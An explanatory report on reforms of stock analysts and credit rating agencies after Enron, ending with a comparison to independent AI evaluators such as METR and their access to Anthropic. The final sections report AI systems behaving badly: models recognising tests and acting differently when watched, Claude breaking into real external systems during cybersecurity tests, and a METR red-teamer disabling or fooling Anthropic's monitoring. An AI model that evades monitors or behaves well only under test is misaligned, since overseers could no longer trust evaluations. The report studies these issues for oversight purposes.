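This argument assumes that Enron could have persuaded people to buy the new shares. If the downgrade had led them to ask harder questions, they might have discovered the $4 billion of disguised loans, and the run might have started in May. Enron could then have gone bankrupt six months earlier. But the banks would not have lent it another $3 billion in October, and nobody would have relied on a BBB+ rating to buy its shares and bonds over the summer.

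The agencies had an even better opportunity when they first rated the debt of Osprey and Marlin. They could have told Enron that promising to repay billions of dollars after a downgrade made the company riskier, and that they would lower its rating unless it removed that promise. Enron could still have afforded to remove it, and no agency would have had to choose between an accurate rating and the company's survival.

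## What did the reforms change, and did they work?

The reforms that followed Enron made it harder for bankers to influence analysts. Analysts' recommendations then became less favorable and depended less on banking business. Reform of the rating agencies achieved much less. Congress passed no law on them until 2006, too late to affect most of the mortgage ratings that failed in 2007 and 2008. A tougher law in 2010 largely failed to make the agencies liable for careless ratings or to end the issuer's right to choose who rates it.

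| Problem in 2001 | Reform | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers influenced analysts' pay and ratings | Exchange rules and Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002), settlement with banks (2003) | Fewer "buys", and banking ties stopped making a "buy" more likely |
| Bank customers saw only the bank's own research | Banks had to supply independent research | Requirement expired in 2009 |
| The SEC barely supervised rating agencies | Registration (2006) and yearly examinations (2010) | Examiners keep finding faults but may not judge the ratings |
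| Investors could rarely sue the agencies | Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Agencies withheld their ratings from offering documents |
| Issuers chose their own agency | Assignment board (proposed in 2010) | Never adopted |
| Regulations required ratings | Dodd-Frank Act | Many federal rules changed, but insurers still use ratings to set capital |

### New rules for analysts

In May 2002 the SEC approved Rule 2711 of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokerage industry's own regulator, and similar changes to the New York Stock Exchange's Rule 472. In July, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its main response to Enron and other accounting scandals. Section 501 of the act required rules of this kind.

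The rules barred bankers from supervising analysts or deciding their pay, and barred firms from basing an analyst's pay on particular banking deals. Each firm also had to publish what share of its ratings amounted to "buy", "hold" and "sell", so it had to put a label like J.P. Morgan's "long-term buy" into one of the three groups. Regulation AC, a separate SEC rule from 2003, required analysts to certify that their reports expressed their real views.

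Section 501 also barred firms from retaliating against an analyst whose negative report might cost them banking business. That would have covered John Olson, if Merrill did push him out over his Enron rating. But the ban didn't apply to a bank's clients, so Enron could still have left Merrill out of a share sale because it disliked Merrill's research. Certification would have caught Merrill's internet analysts, who privately despised shares they recommended, but probably not Curt Launer, who seems to have believed what he wrote about Enron.

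The Global Research Analyst Settlement went further, but only for the firms that signed it. Ten banks agreed to it in April 2003, and two more joined in 2004. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) names all 12 firms. Seven of them were among the 15 that covered Enron, including the employers of all four analysts who testified to the Senate.

Roland (2025), in *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement*, put the settlement at $875 million, which covers only the penalties and surrendered profits paid by the first ten banks. The banks also committed $432.5 million to independent research and $80 million to investor education, for a total of about $1.4 billion. Henry Blodget of Merrill and Jack Grubman, Salomon's telecommunications analyst, accepted lifetime bans from the industry.

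The banks had to separate their research and banking departments, and a lawyer or compliance officer had to chaperone most conversations between the two. For five years, each bank also had to give its customers research from at least three independent firms, so they could see a second opinion on a company from someone its bankers didn't pay. This was sensible, although independent firms had a worse record than banks at picking shares to avoid. In Enron's case, customers would have benefited from Off Wall Street's research but not from Bernstein's.

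### Did recommendations improve?

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared recommendations before and after the rules and the settlement. Favorable recommendations became rarer, and share prices reacted more to them. Neutral and negative ones became more common, and prices reacted less to them. Before the reforms, analysts whose bank did business with a company were more likely to recommend it than other analysts were. That difference disappeared afterwards, but these analysts were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations.

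Recommendations became less informative overall, which is harder to count as a success. This may be partly because many firms replaced their five-grade scales with three-grade ones. Suppose an analyst considers three shares excellent, four fairly good and three dull. On the old scale, the analyst could rate them "strong buy", "buy" and "hold". On the new one, the analyst might keep "buy" for the three excellent shares and rate the other seven "hold". Investors would then learn more from a "buy" than before and less from a "hold", even though the analyst hasn't changed any opinion.

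So some of the apparent new honesty was probably relabeling. The better evidence that the reforms worked is that banking ties stopped predicting "buys", which relabeling doesn't easily explain. Wang and Kadan's *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, an earlier version of the research, concluded that the rules had "partially achieved" their goal.

*NASD Rule 2711 and Changes in Analysts' Independence in Making Stock Recommendations* used a different test, estimating what each share was worth from the analysts' own profit forecasts and comparing that with the share price. After the 2002 rule, recommendations were more closely related to these estimates and less closely related to banking conflicts.

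All of these results are hard to interpret because the rules arrived just after a stock market boom had ended, when analysts might have become more cautious anyway. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2015) addressed this by comparing the United States with other countries. It studied analysts whose banks had ties to companies making acquisitions. After the reforms, these analysts' optimism in the 180 days around a merger announcement fell significantly more in the United States than elsewhere. The evidence was mixed for the 90 days before an announcement, when a bank might most want to please a client.

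Analysts have since found a new way to signal their strongest opinions, often marking some of their "buys" as top picks. Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues, in *Are Analyst “Top Picks” Informative?*, found that a portfolio of top picks beat its expected return by 17.6 percent a year. They also warned that conflicts of interest could influence which shares receive the label.

None of these studies measured whether analysts became better at spotting a company like Enron. The reforms weakened one cause of the unanimous "buy" ratings of October 2001, which was analysts' ties to investment banking. They did little about the other causes, since an analyst without those ties can still trust bad accounts or follow other analysts.

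### What remains of the settlement

Very little of the settlement is still in force. The requirement to supply independent research lapsed in 2009, and a court removed or changed other terms in 2010. In 2015 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which had replaced the NASD, adopted Rule 2241 to deal with the same conflicts at all brokerages. In 2025 the banks asked to end the remaining terms, and the SEC agreed on December 5. The court has since approved the change.

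The practical difference is mostly in whether conversations between analysts and bankers must be chaperoned. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) explains that Rule 2241 lets each firm design its own barriers and allows harmless contacts between the two groups. The bans on bankers controlling research or analysts' pay remain.

Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC until early 2001, warned in the *Wall Street Journal* that the change might corrupt analysts again. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied in *Time to Move On* that the rules now cover over 250 firms that the settlement did not. He also addressed Levitt's example of an analyst at a firm outside the settlement who had improperly solicited work on a share offering. FINRA had punished that firm, but it had also punished several of the settlement banks over the same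 offering, so Cook concluded that the settlement hadn't prevented the misconduct. That is a fair point against chaperones, but the rules he prefers also applied to those firms and hadn't prevented it either.

SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda, in a statement carried by Markets Media, blamed the settlement for a decline in research on small and medium-sized companies. The settlement could plausibly have had this effect, because banking profits used to pay for much of this research. But Cook, who also wanted the settlement to end, attributed the decline to various factors.

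### The first law on rating agencies

Sarbanes-Oxley imposed no new duties on rating agencies but ordered the SEC to study them. The SEC's study, published in January 2003, raised most of the problems the Senate committee's staff had found, including conflicts of interest, weak oversight and barriers to new competitors, but left the solutions for later.

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act followed in September 2006. It replaced the SEC staff's informal letters with a registration process that any agency could use, and required agencies to have written policies for managing conflicts of interest. It also barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. SEC staff therefore warn in their annual report (SEC, 2025) that registration is not a "seal of approval".

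One of the SEC's rules under the act bars an agency from rating a client that provided 10 percent or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year. Based on 2001 figures, Enron would have had to pay Moody's almost $70 million a year to reach that limit, probably far more than it did pay. The rule is more likely to affect small agencies, and the SEC has given one of them, Kroll Bond Rating Agency, a temporary exemption.

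The SEC began registering agencies under the new system in 2007. By then the agencies had rated most of the mortgage securities that were about to fail.

### Mortgage ratings as a test of issuer pressure

A bank makes a mortgage security by pooling thousands of home loans and selling slices of the income from them. The lowest slices absorb the first losses, so the top ones can be safer than the average loan. Banks designed each deal to get the agencies' top rating on as much of it as possible.

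Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress. Only six private US companies held that rating in early 2010. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

After Enron, staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs doubted that issuers could put much pressure on a rating agency. But mortgage securities came from a few large banks, and a bank could take its next deal to another agency. Even at the 2 to 3 basis points that agencies charged for simple bonds, a bank that packaged $50 billion of mortgages a year would have paid an agency $10 million to $15 million annually. Structured finance, which includes mortgage securities, grew from a third of Moody's revenue in 2000 to 44 percent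 in 2006.

SEC examiners reported in July 2008 that the agencies' policies had let some people involved in rating these deals discuss fees. They quoted an analyst who complained that her firm's model missed much of a deal's risk and added that the deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

Pressure from the banks was only one cause of the faulty mortgage ratings. The agencies' models relied on data from a period when house prices had never fallen sharply nationwide, and many borrowers or lenders had lied about the loans. An agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistakes, though it would have had less reason to keep using a doubtful model. The mortgage ratings show that the Senate staff were wrong to treat the conflict as generally harmless, because it became much more dangerous when a few clients supplied a large part of the revenue. They don't show that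 issuer pressure raised Enron's rating.

The agencies eventually paid for some of this. S&P settled with federal and state governments for $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's for $864 million in 2017. These cases relied mostly on laws that private investors can't use.

### July 2010, when the agencies withheld their ratings

The Dodd-Frank Act, which became law on July 21, 2010, tried to make the agencies legally responsible in two ways. First, investors suing for fraud could now meet the requirement to allege recklessness by showing that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts it relied on, or to verify them with an independent source. Such a failure is still harder to show than carelessness, but the change reduced the advantage of asking few questions.

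Second, the act repealed the exemption that had protected established agencies when a company quoted their ratings in the documents for a public offering. An agency now had to consent to the quotation. If it consented, investors could sue it over a misleading rating, and to defend itself it would have to show that it had investigated reasonably. Auditors had accepted this kind of liability for decades.

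Moody's, S&P and Fitch refused to consent to the use of their ratings in offering documents. For ordinary corporate bonds this hardly mattered, because the issuer could leave the rating out and investors could look it up elsewhere. But an SEC rule required the documents for many asset-backed securities, such as bonds backed by car loans, to state the rating. Without the agencies' consent, nobody could lawfully sell these securities to the public, and new offerings stopped.

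The market was closed only briefly. On July 22 the SEC's staff wrote to Ford's finance company that they would not recommend enforcement action against it if it left the ratings out. Other issuers could rely on the same letter. The staff first allowed this for six months and in November extended it indefinitely. Investors went on using the ratings, and the agencies avoided the new liability.

The agencies had some reason to refuse. A rating is a forecast, and a jury that knows a bond defaulted may struggle to judge fairly whether the forecast was reasonable. The agencies also had no time to price the new risk into their fees. But the episode showed how much power they had when they withheld a rating. In 2010 all three used that power within days to protect themselves, and the SEC's staff gave way, although none of them had used it on Enron in 2001.

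*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that corporate bond ratings became lower after the act, but not more accurate. The agencies gave more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. This looks like an effort to avoid blame. An agency that fears lawsuits or public anger over high ratings can protect itself by investigating more, but rating everybody a little lower is cheaper.

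### The board that would have chosen the agency

Senator Al Franken made the most direct attack on the issuer-pays model. The Senate adopted his amendment to the Dodd-Frank bill in May 2010 by 64 votes to 35. Issuers of structured finance would still have paid for the first rating, but a board made up mostly of investors would have assigned the agency. The board could have used a lottery or given more work to agencies with better records. The issuer could then have bought further ratings from any agency it chose.

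The plan rested on the idea that payment does little harm if the payer can't choose whom to pay. A bank unhappy with a strict rating could not have punished the agency by taking its next deal elsewhere. Smaller agencies could also have entered the market without first winning over the banks.

There were good objections. Investors might have mistaken an assigned rating for a government endorsement. An agency guaranteed a share of the work might have had less reason to do it well unless the board could measure accuracy, which would have been hard because a rating on a 30-year mortgage bond can take years to prove right or wrong. Issuers could also have bought a second, more generous rating and advertised that one.

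In the final act, Congress replaced the board with a study and told the SEC to act on the results if it judged that necessary. According to the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, the SEC asked for comments in May 2011 and sent its report to Congress in December 2012. The report described the options without choosing one. The SEC held a public discussion in May 2013 and has never proposed a rule. Since nobody tried the plan, there is no evidence on whether it would have worked.

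### Information and legal reliance

Dodd-Frank also ended the Regulation FD exemption that let companies give private information to rating agencies. Enron gave little reason for this change, since the agencies there had special access and failed to use it. The change had little practical effect, because the regulation still lets a company share information with anyone who agrees to keep it confidential.

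Another requirement fits the Enron case better. With each rating, an agency must now publish a form that describes the data it relied on and assesses their quality. Had this rule applied in 2001, investors should have learned from the form that Enron had refused to show its trading results. But an agency can still fill in the form with vague language.

The act also required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. National banks must now judge for themselves whether a bond is investment grade, and the SEC took ratings out of the 1975 capital rule that had created the NRSRO status. These changes were an imperfect test of law professor Frank Partnoy's theory that the agencies mainly sold a regulatory license. If that were all they sold, their business should have shrunk. But Moody's ratings revenue was $2.9 billion in 2023, more than four times what it was in 2001.

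A weaker form of Partnoy's theory still holds, because much of the reliance on ratings had moved elsewhere or had never been federal. State insurance regulators still use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold. Many pension funds and investment managers have guidelines that name Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and some bond indexes admit only bonds with ratings from particular agencies. Congress could not eliminate these uses of ratings by changing federal rules.

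### Did more competition help?

The 2006 act was supposed to improve ratings partly by increasing competition. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, tested that idea using the growth of Fitch, which had gone from a minor agency to a serious rival to Moody's and S&P by the mid-2000s. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare Moody's and S&P's ratings where competition was strong and where it was weak.

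Competition seemed to make ratings worse. As Fitch's share of an industry rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings in that industry. Their ratings also matched bond yields less closely and became poorer predictors of default. Becker and Milbourn argued that a good reputation is worth less to an agency that has to share future profits with a rival, so the agency has less reason to protect it by being strict.

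Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) reexamined the result and disagreed. They argued that the industries where Fitch had grown differed from others in ways that also affected ratings. After accounting for those differences, they found no sign that Fitch's growth had inflated the other agencies' ratings. So it is uncertain whether competition did harm, but neither study found the benefit Congress had hoped for.

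Egan-Jones's arrival had a different effect, making S&P's ratings more responsive to risk, probably because investors paid Egan-Jones. A company can bargain for a better rating by threatening to move its business from Moody's to Fitch, but it can't easily use an investor-paid agency this way. Competition for issuers and competition for investors may therefore push ratings in opposite directions.

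### The agencies today

Ten agencies were registered with the SEC at the end of 2024, up from three at the time of Enron. The big three still dominate, but less so outside government bonds.

| At the end of 2023 | Share held by Moody's, S&P and Fitch |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 94% (99% in 2007) |
| Government securities | 99% |
| All ratings except government securities | 79% |
| Corporate issuers | 86% |
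| Asset-backed securities | 67% |
| Insurance companies | 59% |
| Revenue of all registered agencies in 2023 | 92% |

Issuers still pay for most ratings. But SEC staff describe a growing business in private ratings, which an agency gives only to the client or to selected investors, so outsiders can't check them. Insurers use many of these ratings. An insurer has to hold less capital against an investment with a better rating, so it may want a generous rating as much as the issuer does.

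Small and medium-sized agencies issue over 80 percent of the private ratings on insurers' investments, and Egan-Jones and Kroll issue most of those. A study by the state insurance regulators' association found that the smaller agencies' private ratings were notably higher on average than the association's own assessments, according to a press account in the *ESMA public response annex*. The association later withdrew the study. Kroll called the research statistically unsound and accused Fitch of promoting it to win business. The dispute is unresolved, but the incentive to inflate ratings is clear enough. Egan-Jones had an advantage in 2001 because its clients wanted early warnings, but some of its clients today would be better off without such warnings.

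In 2013 the SEC barred Egan-Jones from rating government and asset-backed securities as a registered agency for at least 18 months, because it had overstated its experience in its application. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported that when the firm reapplied, the SEC questioned whether it had the money and managers to produce sound ratings consistently. The SEC rejected the application on August 12, 2026. Egan-Jones (2026) said it expected to be able to address the concerns. In its filing for 2023, the firm reported 14,249 ratings and 20 analysts, or about 712 ratings per analyst. Moody's had about 408 per analyst, and most of its ratings were for government securities, where one borrower can have many bonds.

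SEC staff now examine every agency each year, instead of roughly every five years as in 2001. Their 2024 examinations found apparent violations at eight of the ten agencies. They considered three of these serious enough to threaten the quality or objectivity of ratings:

- **A large agency:** An analyst voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. The agency reported this itself and dismissed the analyst.
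- **A medium-sized agency:** Its rating committees failed for about five years to apply all the relevant methods to one borrower.
- **A small agency:** A senior employee who sold ratings discussed with an analyst the need to change many of them, and a committee then met at short notice to act on them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings.

Examiners have found similar faults for years. In 2013 they found that six agencies had not followed their own methods and that four had failed to keep their rating work separate from their business side, as Carrier Management (2013) reported. In another year they found that an agency had delayed downgrading several structured deals to give the issuers time to rearrange them, according to GlobalCapital's *SEC Cites Compliance Concerns At Credit Raters*. Moody's had done something similar for Enron on November 8, 2001.

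Examiners who look every year will find more problems, so repeated findings don't necessarily mean that the agencies have failed to improve. Most agencies also fix what the examiners point out. But in its reports, the SEC doesn't identify which agency did what, so investors can't use them to avoid a careless agency, and that agency loses little business when examiners catch it.

One of the lesser findings from 2024 was that a small agency did not follow its own policy of withdrawing a rating when it did not receive the information needed to monitor it. The agency kept a rating in place even though the borrower failed to supply financial information for three quarters.

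## How much do private AI evaluators depend on the companies they test?

Private AI evaluators depend on AI companies much more for access than for money. METR, the best documented of them, takes no cash from the companies whose models it tests. But it can study unreleased models and internal records only when a company agrees, and the company can remove sensitive material before METR publishes. METR has still criticized these companies more openly than the rating agencies criticized Enron. In October 2026, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's Claude models was low, but called the company's evidence far from adequate.

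### The main evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with about 35 employees. It studies whether AI systems could do serious harm by acting on their own. Apollo Research, in London, tests models for scheming, which means secretly working toward goals the people in charge would not approve of. Epoch AI tracks progress in AI and builds benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators.

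| Evaluator | Who pays | What it can examine | Who controls publication | If a company declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors; companies supply free use of models | Internal reports, records, staff and some unreleased models | METR, but the company can redact | Only released models and public documents |
| Apollo Research | Donors, and probably companies for some work | Early versions of models | Often the company, in its own report on the model | Only released models |
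| Epoch AI | Donors, and companies that commission work | Mostly released models | Epoch AI | Little changes |
| Accenture | Presumably Anthropic | Work inside Anthropic | Presumably depends on the contract | No evaluation |

Unlike a bond issuer that went without a rating in 2001, an AI company that turns an evaluator away mostly risks criticism.

### Fees, free access and donations

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is not financially independent. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which these companies bill customers for using their models. Gyges thought the tokens were worth millions of dollars but trusted METR not to resell them. The tokens therefore don't make anyone at METR richer, but if a company stopped supplying them, METR would have to buy them or do less research.

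An evaluator that depends on access doesn't earn a larger fee for a friendly verdict, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and it could study few others instead. Enron provided a tiny part of any rating agency's revenue. By contrast, only four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If METR relied on all four equally, each would supply a quarter of its inside access, well above the SEC's 10 percent limit on a rating agency's revenue from one client. Access isn't revenue, but METR's dependence on a few companies is more like that of the agencies that rated mortgage securities for a few large banks.

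Donations offset some of this pressure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits "generous support from donors" for part of its recent hiring, and donors could keep funding METR if a company stopped working with it.

Gyges traced some of the donors' money back to people with a stake in Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a program at RAND, a research organization. That program had been financed by Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose own main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspected that the money had been meant for METR all along but admitted having no proof. Even if this is true, people who pay for research into AI's dangers presumably want to hear about them, so it is unclear whether their influence would make METR easier or harder on Anthropic.

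The personal ties are better documented, because METR disclosed some of them. It has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Coefficient Giving whom METR thanked in some early work, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient Giving. Gyges argued that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, but auditors have such rules because outsiders usually can't tell whether a finding has been softened.

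Accenture's business ties to Anthropic raise a more familiar problem. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. Accenture earns about $70 billion a year, so it hardly depends on Anthropic. Merrill Lynch also called Enron a small client, but the bankers who handled Enron's business cared a great deal about it. Arthur Andersen also sold Enron consulting while auditing its accounts.

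### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know this. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said that Epoch's contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train its models on them.

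Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. But most people who read about the score in December didn't know about the promise, while investors in 2001 at least knew that Enron paid for its ratings.

Epoch then published the terms of the deal and set aside 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI. In April 2025 it tested the public release of o3, which solved only about 10 percent. The lower score doesn't prove the first was dishonest, because the released model was a different version, OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, and the set of problems had changed.

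### What Anthropic has shown METR

METR's access to Anthropic grew unevenly between 2025 and late 2026. The table lists METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims about risk and METR's own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

| METR's publication | What METR saw | What the public did not see |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage risk | Full drafts, written answers and staff interviews | Passages that Anthropic redacted from its report |
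| March 2026, sabotage risk | The full report, and answers to over two dozen questions | Five redacted passages |
| May 2026, automated research | The report and other private material | Some of that material |
| October 2026, misalignment | Only Anthropic's internal report | Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report |
| November 2026, automated research and its speed | The internal report, test scores for unreleased models, training data and staff | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

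The first two rows describe METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people would have company equipment and a workspace. That is more than the two analysts a rating agency usually assigned to a company like Enron, though it may seem few for a company with thousands of employees.

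### The October 2026 review

In its second *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic had called the risk "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably could not do much harm in secret, and that the misalignment Anthropic knew about would probably cause little harm. It also argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior was very unlikely, and that if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards such as monitoring would probably stop many of its attempts.

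Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR had arranged the review before Anthropic announced the new access for six embedded staff, so the reviewers did not have that access.

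Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They were much less convinced by the rest of Anthropic's argument, which was that training had made the models trustworthy and that safeguards would stop them.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

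METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its verdict. METR cited limited capability, which is a sound reason to call a model safe but weakens as models become more capable. The rating agencies kept Enron at investment grade in November 2001 because of a planned merger, which fell through in a single day. METR's reason will probably not disappear that quickly, but Anthropic and its competitors are working hard to build the more capable models that would remove it.

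The review was also about three months out of date when it appeared on October 20, since it concerned the models of July.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. That counts in Anthropic's favor, because the review was critical. Still, a veto can matter even when a company never uses it, because evaluators know about it while they write, and readers who see only the published reviews can't tell whether others were vetoed.

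METR had also accepted a conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it in an earlier review. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample and question wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

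### The redactions of November 2026

METR got much more information for its next study, but the public saw less of the evidence behind it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29 Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected.

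Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

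METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. It also acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

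METR's private access revealed a detail that the public report had left unclear. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

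The public statement was not false, and it is nothing like Enron's supposedly complete lists of its affiliates. But a small difference could matter here. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company close to a threshold has a reason to say it is below it, even if the measurement is too rough to tell.

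### How this compares with Enron

| | Rating agencies and Enron | METR and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Enron paid a fee | Donors pay, but companies give free use of models |
| Private documents | Presentations that left out partnerships and disguised loans | Internal reports that include passages cut from the public ones |
| Refusals | Enron withheld its trading results, and the agencies accepted this | Anthropic could decline requests, but gave more than METR expected |
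| The evaluator's own evidence | Very little; S&P did not read the proxy statement | Its own tests of models and safeguards |
| What the public heard about gaps | Nothing about the missing trading results | METR described the important redactions |
| Strongest response | Withdraw the rating | Criticize the company or refuse to give a verdict |

The biggest difference is that an AI evaluator can test the product. Moody's couldn't run Enron to see how much cash it produced, but METR can give a model a task and watch what it does. METR can also test a company's safeguards. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model. According to METR, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. METR judged that the models of that time would have found this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher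 almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attack.

A request for evidence can also lead a company to find problems it had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, and that staff noticed the omission only in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have been hiding the fourth incident, but it took a specific request to make people look again. The rating agencies made few such requests of Enron.

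One evaluator, Apollo Research, even declined to give a formal assessment. In early 2026 it tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the model's release. The model's output often included remarks that it might be in a test. According to Anthropic's report on the model, Apollo declined because it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Under its own policy, S&P could have done the same with Enron. But Anthropic released the model anyway, whereas Enron could hardly have carried on without a rating.

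Evaluators also face a difficulty that the agencies did not. Enron's managers and bankers knew about the disguised loans, so the information was in somebody's files. Even an honest AI company may not know what its model would do in an unusual situation. Its documents wouldn't settle that, so the evaluator has to rely on tests.

### When the model suspects a test

Tests work poorly if a model recognizes them and changes its behavior. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own assessment and acknowledges that its models might notice tests more often than it believes.

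Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found a related effect in August 2026. They gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the differences were small on average. But when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognized the user. Newer models don't, which makes the change harder to detect.

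To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that each test has a 30 percent chance of catching a misaligned model that can't detect it is being tested. Ten independent tests would then have a 97 percent chance of catching such a model. If the model passed all ten, the chance that it was misaligned would fall from 5 percent to about 0.15 percent.

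Suppose a misaligned model recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Each test has only a 3 percent chance of catching it, and ten tests together have a 26 percent chance. After ten passes, the chance that the model is misaligned is still 3.7 percent, so we have learned very little from the tests. Running 100 tests would raise the chance of catching it to 95 percent, but only if it recognized some tests and missed others more or less at random. If every test looked artificial in the same way, the model could pass all 100.

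A model can learn during training that careful behavior scores better when a situation looks like a test. This is somewhat like Enron arranging its finances to meet the credit rating agencies' criteria, except that no person has to intend it.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was less convinced by checking random conversations, because it doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, since ordinary use is more realistic than a test but may rarely give a model an opportunity to do something catastrophic.

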